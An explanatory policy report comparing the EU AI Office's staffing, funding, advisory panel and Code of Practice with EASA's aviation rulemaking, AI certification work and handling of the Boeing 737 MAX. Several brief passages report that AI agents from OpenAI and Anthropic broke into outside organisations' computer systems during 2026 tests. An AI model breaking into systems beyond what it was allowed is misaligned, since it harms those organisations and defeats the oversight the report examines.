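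Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in 2026, before the enforcement powers took effect in August, that the AI Office employed more than 140 people. More than 40 of them worked in the AI Safety unit, and most of these had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The European Commission's page still listed "more than 125" staff after May 2026, but that figure was probably out of date.

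In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) gave a lower figure on 28 July for the unit that evaluates models. That figure may be older or cover only some of the staff. Either way, the AI Safety unit has roughly 40 people, and the other five units, management and advisers total about 100. The Commission's page and Virkkunen's reply give no separate figures for those five units.

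The closest match at EASA for these 40 people is the 252 full-time equivalents it used for product certification, about six times as many. Comparing them with all 830 EASA positions would be misleading, because that total includes accountants, rule-writers and inspectors of national authorities, while the 40 work on model safety alone.

Even that comparison is imperfect, because EASA handles far more products from far more companies, and some lawyers in the AI Office's Regulation and Compliance unit also supervise models. The number of staff per company is a better measure. If 15 companies had models with systemic risk, a unit of 40 would have fewer than three people per company, including managers and those who develop tests. A company may release several models a year, and a single model report may cover four or more kinds of risk.

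### Pay, contracts and nationality

AI companies compete with the Office for staff and pay much more. Transformer found salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's job advertisements in 2025. EU staff pay a low EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and many receive allowances for working abroad or raising children. But technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year.

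Hiring is also slow. Transformer reported that the process took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Office still recruited specialists from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. At least two of its staff left for employers like these in 2025.

The UK institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them in technical roles. It can pay more than ordinary civil service rates and can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. It has no law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on research and testing. Its success in hiring suggests that a government body can attract AI specialists if its employment rules are flexible enough.

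The AI Office has less freedom in hiring. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applications for the enforcement team, requires EU citizenship and knowledge of two official EU languages. Candidates must also pass a general EU selection test before the Commission can hire them.

In that call, the Commission expects to hire about 40 people in 2027, including technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. It wants people who can test models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights from theft, audit companies and forecast AI progress. It also warns applicants that it may postpone or stop recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034.

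The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a maximum of six. A new specialist spends most of the first contract on probation, because graduate-level contract staff have a nine-month probation period, according to a vacancy notice for a lawyer, the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026).

Making the AI Office a separate agency would solve only part of this problem. An agency could offer some contract staff indefinite contracts, according to the vacancy notice, while the AI Office's contract staff face the six-year limit. But EASA uses the same EU pay scales as the Commission, so an AI agency couldn't match private salaries either. The pay scales cause less trouble in aviation, where engineers rarely get million-dollar offers.

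### Funding without fees

The Commission's budget funds the AI Office, and AI companies pay no fees for the supervision of their models. Transformer cites figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, of €46.5 million in funding for the Office and an initial £100 million for the UK institute. These are not annual budgets, so they aren't directly comparable with EASA's €259 million a year.

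The Office charges no fees, so a rise in its workload brings in no extra money. If ten new companies released models with systemic risk next year, the Commission would have to move staff from other work or ask Parliament and the Council for more. Fines wouldn't add to the Office's funding either, because they go into the EU's general budget.

The EU could charge AI companies for supervision without creating an agency. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission already charges very large platforms and search engines an annual fee to cover its supervision costs. The law limits that fee to 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual net income. A similar limit would work badly for AI models, because a company with powerful models can still make a loss. A fee based on turnover, or on the number of models with systemic risk, would be more reliable.

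### Help from other bodies

The AI Office can get technical help from elsewhere in the EU administration. For example, DG CONNECT gets support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Pisonero Hernández also reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities had prompted the parliamentary question to Virkkunen. The offer gives EU specialists a chance to learn about an advanced model, but a company can set conditions on voluntary access that it couldn't impose in a formal evaluation.

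The Commission also contracts out evaluation work. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, including risk modelling and test development. There were separate contracts for subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical or biological weapons. This lets the Office use specialist laboratories and testing firms whose staff are unlikely to take a one-year job in Brussels.

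The Office's lead scientific adviser is supposed to oversee the scientific quality of its work on general-purpose models, especially their testing. The adviser is outside the six units, so the job covers the whole Office. Applications closed in December 2024, but Transformer reported about nine months later that the Office still hadn't hired anyone. The Commission's page now lists the position without naming the person who holds it. One adviser can improve the design of tests and challenge weak conclusions, but can't examine every company's evidence.

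### The scientific panel

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a larger group of advisers, the scientific panel. The Commission adopted the panel's detailed rules in March 2025 and then invited applications for up to 60 places with renewable two-year terms. According to Uuk, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair.

The Commission selects the members, who must have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI and be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. The Commission must also ensure a fair balance of men and women and of countries. Each member must publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures for handling conflicts of interest.

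The independence rule removes a conflict of interest, but it also excludes current employees of leading AI companies, who know the most about how those companies train the newest models. The panel therefore has to rely on former employees, academics, independent testers and other outside observers.

The panel mainly supports the AI Office on general-purpose models. It helps develop evaluation methods, advises on which models pose systemic risk and warns the Office about dangers. National authorities can also ask for its help. The Commission pays experts for certain tasks, and under the Digital Omnibus on AI, Member States may have to pay at the same rate. The European Union says this change simplifies the fee structure. A small country without its own AI testers can now estimate the cost of expert help more easily, although it will compete with the AI Office for the experts' time.

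### Qualified alerts

The panel's most important power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office under Article 90. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

An alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and identify a contact at the company. If researchers found that a newly released model could disable the control systems of water treatment plants, the panel could describe the experiments, explain why the danger is real and send the alert to the Office. If the panel needed more evidence from the company first, it would have to request it through the Commission.

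Christoph explains that after an alert, the Commission may use its investigative powers, including evaluating the model. It must first inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board. Article 90 doesn't require the Commission to investigate and sets no deadline for a decision, whereas a national authority that asks the Office to act on an AI system gets an answer within four months.

An alert still puts some pressure on the Commission, because it creates a written record that experts the Commission chose had warned it of a specific danger and given their reasons. If the model later caused serious harm, commissioners would have to explain to Parliament why they had done nothing.

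The panel has had little time to use this power. In November 2026, Uuk described meetings at which the panel's leaders discussed cooperation with the AI Act's other advisory bodies, but mentioned no alert. The Commission can question OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents without an alert, so the lack of one doesn't mean the panel considered the incidents harmless.

### How many supervisors are enough?

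Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank, concluded that the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate. It recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already called in December 2024 for at least 200 people across the AI Safety and the Regulation and Compliance units combined.

Pour Demain also campaigns for stronger enforcement, so it has a reason to prefer a high number. Christoph reports the figure of 160 without the calculation behind it. Such a number depends on how many companies, risks and investigations the staff must cover, and how many people each needs. If 12 companies have models with systemic risk and each needs five supervisors, that takes 60 people. If each of the four risks in the Code of Practice also needs eight specialists to develop tests, and two investigations need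 ten people each, the total is 60 + 32 + 20, or 112 people. With 24 companies, the total would be 172.

The estimate of 160 is therefore plausible if the industry grows, but small changes in the assumptions alter the result considerably. A team of three for each company would reduce the first total to 88. All these figures exclude managers and the lawyers who would defend decisions in court.

The Office is well below most of these numbers. Even if all 40 people it plans to hire in 2027 joined the AI Safety unit and nobody left, the unit would have about 80 staff. But some of the recruits will go to Regulation and Compliance, which also has to supervise AI systems.

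Finding 160 qualified EU citizens who would accept the pay is probably harder than funding their posts. EASA has budgeted €137 million for staff costs in 2026, or about €165,000 for each authorised position. At that rate, 160 supervisors would cost around €26 million a year, about as much as EASA's outsourcing budget.

### The duty to provide adequate resources

Under Article 64(3) of the AI Act, added by the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" to perform its duties and use its enforcement powers. Recital 29 of the Omnibus is more specific, calling for enough human, financial and technical resources for the Office to act within a reasonable time, including "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise.

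The Commission's recruitment plans fit poorly with that recital. In the month the Omnibus became law, the Commission advertised about 40 enforcement jobs with one-year contracts. This is legal, because a recital isn't binding and Article 64(3) doesn't mention permanent staff.

The AI Act sets stricter rules for national authorities than for the AI Office. Article 70 requires Member States to give their authorities enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, and to report to the Commission every two years on those authorities' resources. The AI Office has no duty to report on its own resources that often.

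Enforcing Article 64(3) in court would be difficult. Parliament, the Council or a Member State could call on the Commission to provide more staff and, if it failed to respond within two months, sue it for failure to act. The judges would then have to decide what "adequate" means, because the law sets no minimum number of staff. The Commission could answer that it had asked for more posts and that Parliament and the Council had refused, since Article 64(3) applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". A citizen or company would find it even harder to bring such a case, because the duty isn't owed to them individually.

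The article is more useful in political arguments, where Members of the European Parliament can quote it when they negotiate the EU budget or question Virkkunen about delays. The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending, could check whether the Office has enough staff for its tasks. EASA's funding has a firmer basis because the Basic Regulation ties fees to the cost of the work.

### Can advisers replace experienced staff?

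An EASA engineer who has worked on ten aircraft projects has seen test plans from competing manufacturers and knows which "routine" changes have caused trouble before. This experience helps EASA set its level of involvement in the next project.

The scientific panel can't fully provide this knowledge. Its members have other jobs and work on the questions that reach them. They may understand a type of risk better than anyone at the AI Office, but they don't follow every company from one model to the next. They also can't sign a decision or hold daily discussions with a provider on the Commission's behalf.

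However, long experience is less useful in AI than in aviation. An engineer who learned in 1996 how metal wings crack can still use that knowledge, but someone who left an AI company in 2023 may never have worked with agents like those that broke into outside computer systems in 2026. Outside researchers who test new models every month could spot a new danger before the Office's staff do.

Outside experts can also correct the Office. An official who has dealt with the same company for years may begin to accept its way of describing risks. A panel member who depends on neither the company nor a Commission career can more easily say the evidence is weak. The Commission's control over appointments and renewals weakens this protection but doesn't remove it.

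These are good reasons to have a panel, but the Office still needs its own staff to judge whether an alert is convincing, choose the right outside tester and recognise a poor evaluation. Christoph also warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, so the Office can't assume it will always find one in time.

EASA outsources much of its standard inspection work and does most design certification itself, which is a sensible model for the AI Office. The Office could buy narrow tests, such as a biology evaluation or an attempt to break into a company's servers, while its own staff decide what to test and what the results mean.

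Officials who read the confidential model reports for several years will also be able to compare companies' methods in more detail than outsiders can, even though they never certify a model. But a contract specialist who starts in January 2027 will reach the six-year limit in January 2033 and take much of that knowledge away, quite possibly to one of the companies. The permanent posts mentioned in recital 29 would help the Office keep their knowledge.

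## How technical requirements are written

EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes run to more than a thousand pages, including the accompanying explanations. The AI Act sets out its extra duties for models with systemic risk in fewer than 200 words, and a voluntary code supplies most of the detail.

### The layers of aviation rules

Aviation rules have several layers. The upper layers are short and hard to change, while the lower ones are detailed and easier to update. The table shows what each layer contributes, using the evacuation of a large airliner as an example.

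| Layer | Who adopts it | What it contributes on evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements in the Basic Regulation | Parliament and the Council | The design must give people every reasonable chance of getting out quickly |
| Commission acts, such as Part 21 | The Commission, after an opinion from EASA | The manufacturer must show that the design meets its certification basis |
| Certification specifications, here CS-25 | EASA | Everyone on board must be able to get out within 90 seconds under fixed test conditions |
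| Acceptable means of compliance | EASA | Methods of proof that EASA accepts |
| Guidance material | EASA | Explanations and examples |

EASA normally starts by publishing terms of reference. It then drafts a text, often with outside experts, and opens it to public comment as a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA). In its published responses, EASA marks each comment as accepted, partially accepted, noted or not accepted.

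To change a binding rule, EASA sends an opinion to the Commission, which adopts the act. EASA's Executive Director adopts the agency's own specifications and guidance by decision, without a vote by commissioners or national governments. EASA can therefore improve a test method without changing the law.

EASA's certification specifications become binding only when the agency includes them in the certification basis of a particular design. Acceptable means of compliance leave companies more choice. A company that follows one can expect the authority to accept the result, but it may use another method if it shows that the method works equally well.

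Industry also writes standards. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) lists the documents of EUROCAE, an organisation in which manufacturers and authorities develop standards for aviation equipment. EASA can recognise such a standard as an acceptable means of compliance, as it has with EUROCAE's standard for aircraft software.

### Special conditions

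If the certification specifications don't cover part of a design, EASA writes a special condition, an extra technical requirement for that design, as it did for the A321XLR's rear fuel tank. Part 21 allows this for novel features, for unconventional uses, and when experience or a newly identified hazard shows that a design could become unsafe. A special condition must provide the same level of safety as the existing specifications.

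EASA can write special conditions quickly. In March 2026, it gave the public 21 days to comment on a special condition about the display of flight data, and in July it allowed the same time for one about making seats easier to reach for passengers with reduced mobility. Proposals for general rules usually stay open for comment for two to four months.

Special conditions let EASA approve new technology before general rules exist. In June 2020, EASA certified the Pipistrel Velis Electro, a two-seat electric aeroplane, using special conditions for its electric propulsion. Three months later, it began work on general maintenance rules for electric and hybrid aircraft.

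If many projects need the same special condition, EASA can move it into the general specifications. It did this in 2020 with cybersecurity requirements for large aeroplanes, after years of setting them project by project.

The drawbacks of this approach are that manufacturers don't know all the requirements when they start designing and that EASA's specialists have to write new text for each unusual project.

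### The layers for AI models

The AI Act's rules for models also start with short, general duties. Article 53 sets basic duties for all providers, such as documentation and a copyright policy. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluation and cybersecurity.

The Commission explained who has these duties in guidelines published in July 2025. As a rough test, it treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission would have to justify departing from them.

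The Code of Practice explains how to carry out the duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover Article 53, and its safety and security chapter covers Article 55, with ten commitments in about 40 pages.

Under the Code, providers write the most detailed requirements themselves. Each provider's safety and security framework contains the capability tiers and the criteria for acceptable risk. In aviation, EASA writes the equivalent text.

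### Who drafted the Code of Practice

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting, including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment. Work started on 30 September 2024. The experts published three drafts, then the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

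On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board concluded that the Code adequately covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which began to apply the next day. Nobody yet had evidence on whether the Code's procedures would prevent harm.

Civil society groups complained that model providers had too much influence over the Code, partly because the providers had separate workshops with the chairs. Companies also help write aviation rules. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the group that helped EASA develop its first AI proposal included Amazon, Boeing, Thales and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Both regulators need technical knowledge from industry, but EASA drafts and adopts its own specifications, while the AI Office had outside experts draft the Code.

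### What signing changes

By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

A provider that signs the Code can use it to show that it meets its legal duties. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they keep their commitments under the Code, and takes those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show that its own methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests comparing those methods with the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

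Signing the Code doesn't give a provider a "presumption of conformity", as the European Union confirms in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus on AI. If a provider follows the Code and its model still causes serious harm, the Commission can argue that the provider breached Article 55.

The Digital Omnibus on AI also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, which would have given the code "general validity" in the EU. According to the preamble, approval wasn't strictly necessary for a document with such limited legal effect. But the Commission has lost a possible way to extend the Code to companies that refuse to sign.

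The Code works like an acceptable means of compliance, because companies can use its recognised method or propose another. But aviation companies choose how to meet a specification that EASA has already set, while the Code has no separate layer of specifications above it.

### What harmonised standards would add

The AI Act treats the Code as a temporary solution until harmonised standards are available. The European standardisation bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. The Commission would then need evidence to overturn that presumption.

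No harmonised standard has yet replaced the Code. CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on the overdue standards for high-risk AI systems, so the Code will probably remain the main technical document for models for several more years.

Standards would give companies more certainty, but they could make the rules harder to update. The Commission expects to review the Code at least every two years, while a new standard can take longer than that to write.

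### A 90-second test and a "sufficiently robust" safeguard

The evacuation rule in CS-25 applies to aeroplanes with more than 44 passenger seats. The manufacturer has to fill the cabin and get everyone to the ground within 90 seconds. The test takes place in darkness, with no more than half the exits available and bags and blankets in the aisles. At least 40% of the passengers must be women and at least 35% over 50. EASA sometimes accepts a combination of analysis and smaller tests instead.

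In March 2006, Airbus tested the evacuation of an A380 with 853 passengers and 20 crew, who got out in 78 seconds through eight of the 16 exits. Timing the evacuation was enough to show that the aircraft had passed.

The Code commits providers to safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. These safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" against attempts to get around them, given how the provider releases the model.

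| | Evacuation | Safeguards under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Required result | Everyone out within 90 seconds | "Sufficiently robust" safeguards |
| Test conditions | EASA specifies them | The provider largely chooses them |
| Pass mark | EASA sets it | The provider sets it |
| Could two competent inspectors disagree? | Rarely | Easily |

The AI Office could write a more precise requirement, such as that 50 skilled testers, given 40 hours each, must be unable to get usable instructions from a model for any of 20 dangerous tasks. Inspectors could check the result, and the public could compare companies.

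But nobody knows whether 2,000 hours of testing protects well against thousands of real attackers. Companies could also train their models to refuse those 20 tasks and neglect similar ones, and a new attack method could make an earlier pass meaningless. The Code's vague wording at least requires providers to keep up with new methods.

Precise tests have weaknesses in aviation too. Volunteers in evacuation tests know they are being tested and don't stop to collect their luggage. When a Japan Airlines A350 caught fire in Tokyo in January 2024, all 379 people on board survived, but the last of them got out about 18 minutes after landing. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) includes new work on evacuation, particularly on safe routes to the ground from exits over the wings.

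The 90-second limit also came from experience. US regulators set it at two minutes in 1965 and reduced it in 1967. The AI Office could similarly set a provisional pass mark for a few well-understood risks and adjust it as results come in.

### How the AI Act treats AI in aircraft

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act applies directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A, such as medical devices. Aviation is in Section B, along with cars, trains and ships.

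For high-risk AI in Section B products, the amended Article 2 applies only Article 6(1) on classification, Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mainly amend other laws. The rules on regulatory sandboxes also apply, but only after the sector's own law has incorporated the AI Act's requirements.

Article 108 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account in aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The duty originally applied to rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, and the Digital Omnibus on AI added it to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation.

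New aviation rules must "take into account" the AI Act's requirements, which is weaker than having to "apply" them. The Act's preamble refers to the "technical and regulatory specificities" of aviation, and the amended aviation regulation sets no deadline. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, is stricter. It requires new machinery rules to "reflect" the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028.

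The looser wording is workable in aviation because EASA already has to approve the aircraft. If EASA's rules on AI are late, the agency can either refuse to certify a system or write a special condition for it.

Article 60a lets Member States allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products, after notifying the Commission of their testing rules. The tests must also comply with the sector's law, so an AI-equipped prototype aircraft still needs a permit to fly.

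### EASA's first AI proposal

EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, which EASA later extended by a month to 10 March 2026. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. A second proposal is due to connect this material to the rules for each part of aviation.

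In a conference paper, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI according to the role of the human user. The examples below are illustrations.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects or analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting flight data in the background |
| 1 | Helps a person understand a situation or decide | Suggesting diversion airports to a pilot |
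| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes actions under human oversight | Adjusting the route while the pilot monitors it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flying a cargo aircraft with nobody on board |

NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. The required evidence depends on the AI's authority and on how much a failure would affect safety. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would also initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be.

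### Checking a component that learned from data

In conventional aircraft software, an engineer can trace each requirement through the design to particular lines of code, and back again. Training a neural network produces millions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites earlier work for EASA, which described the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". A network with fixed weights can still give the same output every time, but it is difficult to prove that its outputs are acceptable for inputs nobody has tested.

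EASA's answer is "learning assurance", a set of checks on the data, the training and the finished model. Suppose a manufacturer wants to certify a camera system that recognises runways and warns pilots if they are approaching the wrong one. It would have to:

1. define the conditions in which the system will work, such as daylight, paved runways and visibility above five kilometres;
2. collect images that represent those conditions, and keep the training and test images separate;
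3. train the model and check its accuracy and stability;
4. install the model on the aircraft's computer and test it again;
5. monitor its performance in service.

The conditions in the first step are called the "operational design domain". *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA wants evidence that this domain has no safety gaps. One suggested method is to divide the domain into small cells and check each one. If each variable is split into ten ranges, five variables produce 10^5 (100,000) cells and 20 variables produce 10^20, which is far more than anyone could test.

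Ordinary testing also has a statistical limit. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 perfect tests, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. This bound holds only if the test images resemble those the camera will capture in service.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes statistical testing alone as insufficient and discusses mathematical proof. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten safety properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Such a proof covers every input within a defined range. But those networks had only a few hundred artificial neurons each, while the models behind chatbots have billions of adjustable numbers.

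EASA's AI requirements are less precise than its evacuation test. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them. EUROCAE is developing a standard, ED-324, to fill some of this gap, with a target date of December 2026. Like the Code, EASA's AI work therefore has agreed goals but few agreed tests so far. EASA can still withhold approval while the methods improve.

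### People in the cockpit

NPA 2025-07 also covers human factors. In its conference paper, EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. Users need training, suitable alerts, understandable explanations and a realistic way to override the system.

Pilots may start to ignore the runway system if it gives a false warning on every tenth approach, and they may stop checking for themselves if it is right 10,000 times in a row. The manufacturer has to consider both problems, even if the model's accuracy meets the specification.

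Pilots' associations want tighter limits. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) says humans must keep full control and accountability. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that regulators should not give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical situations. That is hard to reconcile with Level 2, in which the AI can act on its own under supervision. Pilots have a professional interest in keeping their role, but they also have to take over when automation fails.

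### What the proposal leaves out

EASA's proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It leaves reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), knowledge-based AI, hybrid systems and generative AI for later, so it offers no route to approval for a cockpit assistant built on a large language model.

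EASA does not allow continuous learning in certified systems. It told Halldale that developers must train a model offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change.

If a company wanted to use a general-purpose model in an aircraft, the AI Office would supervise the model's provider, and EASA would have to approve the aircraft system. The provider might update the model every few months, but the aircraft manufacturer would need a copy that stayed the same, and each new version would count as a design change. It would also be hard to define an operational design domain for a model that can respond to almost any request.

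Language models could enter aviation sooner as office tools. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. For example, an engineer could use a chatbot to draft a certification report if someone else verified it. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes several AI tools shown at an EASA event in September 2026, including one that helps engineers with certification requirements.

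### Progress during 2026

In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which explores possible future rules. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, and was open for comment until 12 August. EASA's announcement doesn't list generative AI among the additions, although its September event included research on large language models.

The formal rules have moved more slowly. AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments on NPA 2025-07 or its second proposal. EASA had planned to publish that proposal in the first quarter of 2026.

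| Step | Maintenance rules for electric and hybrid aircraft | AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference | September 2020 | June 2024 |
| First consultation | December 2021 | November 2025 |
| EASA's opinion to the Commission | June 2024 | Planned for 2026 for the first group of aviation fields |
| Commission rules | January 2025 | Planned for 2027 and 2028 |

EASA's AI project is large, affecting 14 Commission regulations according to the agency's plan. The dates in the table predate the delay to the second proposal, so the later ones may slip too.

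### What the AI Office could copy from special conditions

The AI Office could publish a short technical note when models gain an important ability that the Code doesn't cover well. Suppose several companies release agents that can work unattended for a week, but most safety tests last only a few hours. The Office could draft a two-page note on how to test agents on longer tasks, take comments for three weeks and publish the final version. It would apply the note to every model with that ability, so that competitors face the same expectations.

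The note would have less force than a special condition, because a provider doesn't need a certificate. But the Office could use Article 91 to request any results needed to show compliance, and use the note to explain what it considers good evidence. If an evaluation then raised serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission could order safeguards under Article 93. Providers that used another method could explain why it was equally good.

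The experts who update the Code could later include the notes that worked well and drop the rest. This would let the Office correct a poor test within months. However, its small technical staff would have to write the notes, and a badly chosen test could lead every company to make the same mistake.

### The cost of slow rulemaking

The maintenance rules for electric aircraft took 52 months from the terms of reference to the Commission's regulations. An AI company that released a new model every four months would release 13 in that time. When EASA started work on the rules, GPT-3 was the best-known large language model, and ChatGPT was two years away. By the time the rules were ready, companies were selling models that could work through difficult problems step by step.

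A test method written at the start of such a process would probably have been useless by the end. It might have measured whether a chatbot could describe a cyberattack, when the more urgent question was whether an AI agent could carry one out.

Drafting quickly also has disadvantages. The Code took less than ten months to write, and providers with large legal teams could respond to successive drafts more easily than small charities or universities. EASA's longer process gives outsiders more time to find mistakes, and the agency explains in writing why it rejects their suggestions.

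The AI Office needs to move faster on some rules than on others. Duties to keep records, protect model weights and report incidents will remain useful as models change, so the EU can write them slowly and make them binding. Test methods and capability thresholds go out of date much faster, so short consultations and frequent revisions would help most with these.

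## Two tests of response to failure

EASA suspended flights of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, two days after the aircraft's second fatal crash, and kept it grounded for more than 22 months. In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. By early December, the Commission had sent both companies questions but had not opened formal proceedings. EASA had much stronger tools, but it had earlier approved the faulty aircraft.

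### Why EASA approved the 737 MAX

Boeing is an American company, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its designs first. EASA then decides whether to issue a European type certificate, a step called validation. Under an EU-US agreement in force since 2011, EASA examines selected parts of an American design and relies on the FAA for the rest. The FAA does the same with Airbus designs. The FAA approved the 737 MAX 8 on 8 March 2017, and EASA followed on 27 March.

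The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. The original version relied on a single external sensor. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development, increasing how far it could move the horizontal part of the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In October 2019, a review team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including EASA, found that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a US criminal settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements for the MAX.

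EASA therefore relied on an authority that had incomplete information. EASA's own validation also missed the danger. EASA decides what to check partly based on what is new in a design, and the most dangerous new feature on the MAX looked like a minor adjustment to a familiar aircraft.

### From the first crash to the suspension

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to add flight manual instructions on how to respond if the aircraft pushed its own nose down. EASA adopted that order, as it normally does with directives from the country that certified the design. Aircraft of the same model stayed in service while Boeing began to change the software.

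An internal FAA analysis from December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The public learned of this estimate only a year later.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The next day, China stopped its airlines from flying the MAX. On 12 March, the UK (then still in the EU), Germany, France and several other European countries suspended MAX flights on their own, hours before EASA did.

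That evening, EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive grounding the 737-8 and 737-9 for European operators, and a separate safety directive barring foreign airlines from flying them commercially into, out of or within the EU. Nobody had yet established the cause of the second crash, and the FAA was still defending the aircraft. EASA's stated reason was that it could not rule out a similar cause for both accidents. This was enough, because an airworthiness directive doesn't require proof that anyone broke a rule. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March.

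### EASA's own review

On 1 April 2019, EASA wrote to the FAA with four conditions for the aircraft's return:

1. EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself and would not delegate this to the FAA.
2. EASA would complete a wider, independent review of the design.
3. Investigators would have to understand both accidents well enough.
4. Pilots would have to receive adequate training.

EASA's review started with MCAS and grew to cover the whole flight control system, according to the report the agency published when it ended the suspension. The specialists also looked at how pilots would cope with several alarms at once, because the crews of both flights had faced confusing warnings. In September 2020, EASA's own test pilots flew the modified aircraft in Canada.

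The FAA lifted its ban on the 737 MAX on 18 November 2020. EASA published a draft directive six days later, gave the public 28 days to comment and issued the final version on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA's decision. Airlines had to install new software that compares readings from two sensors, separate some of the wiring, train every MAX pilot in a simulator and fly each aircraft once without passengers.

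EASA went further than the FAA on two points. It let pilots switch off a false stall warning, which shakes the control column and can distract them in an emergency. It also temporarily banned autopilot for certain high-precision approaches. Boeing agreed to develop a third source for the sensor reading, but EASA let the aircraft return to service before this was ready.

### What the case shows about EASA

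The strongest evidence against EASA is the 134 days between the first crash and the suspension, during which a second crash killed 157 people. EASA had its own type certificate to protect and the legal power to act alone, yet it waited for the FAA and Boeing to fix the problem. There were arguments for waiting, since one crash can have many causes. Indonesian investigators later listed nine contributing factors, including poor maintenance and gaps in the crew's response.

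EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before the FAA but after several EASA member states. It then examined the flight controls itself, which it had not done in 2017. Because European airlines couldn't use the aircraft without EASA's consent, Boeing had to answer the agency's questions, however long that took.

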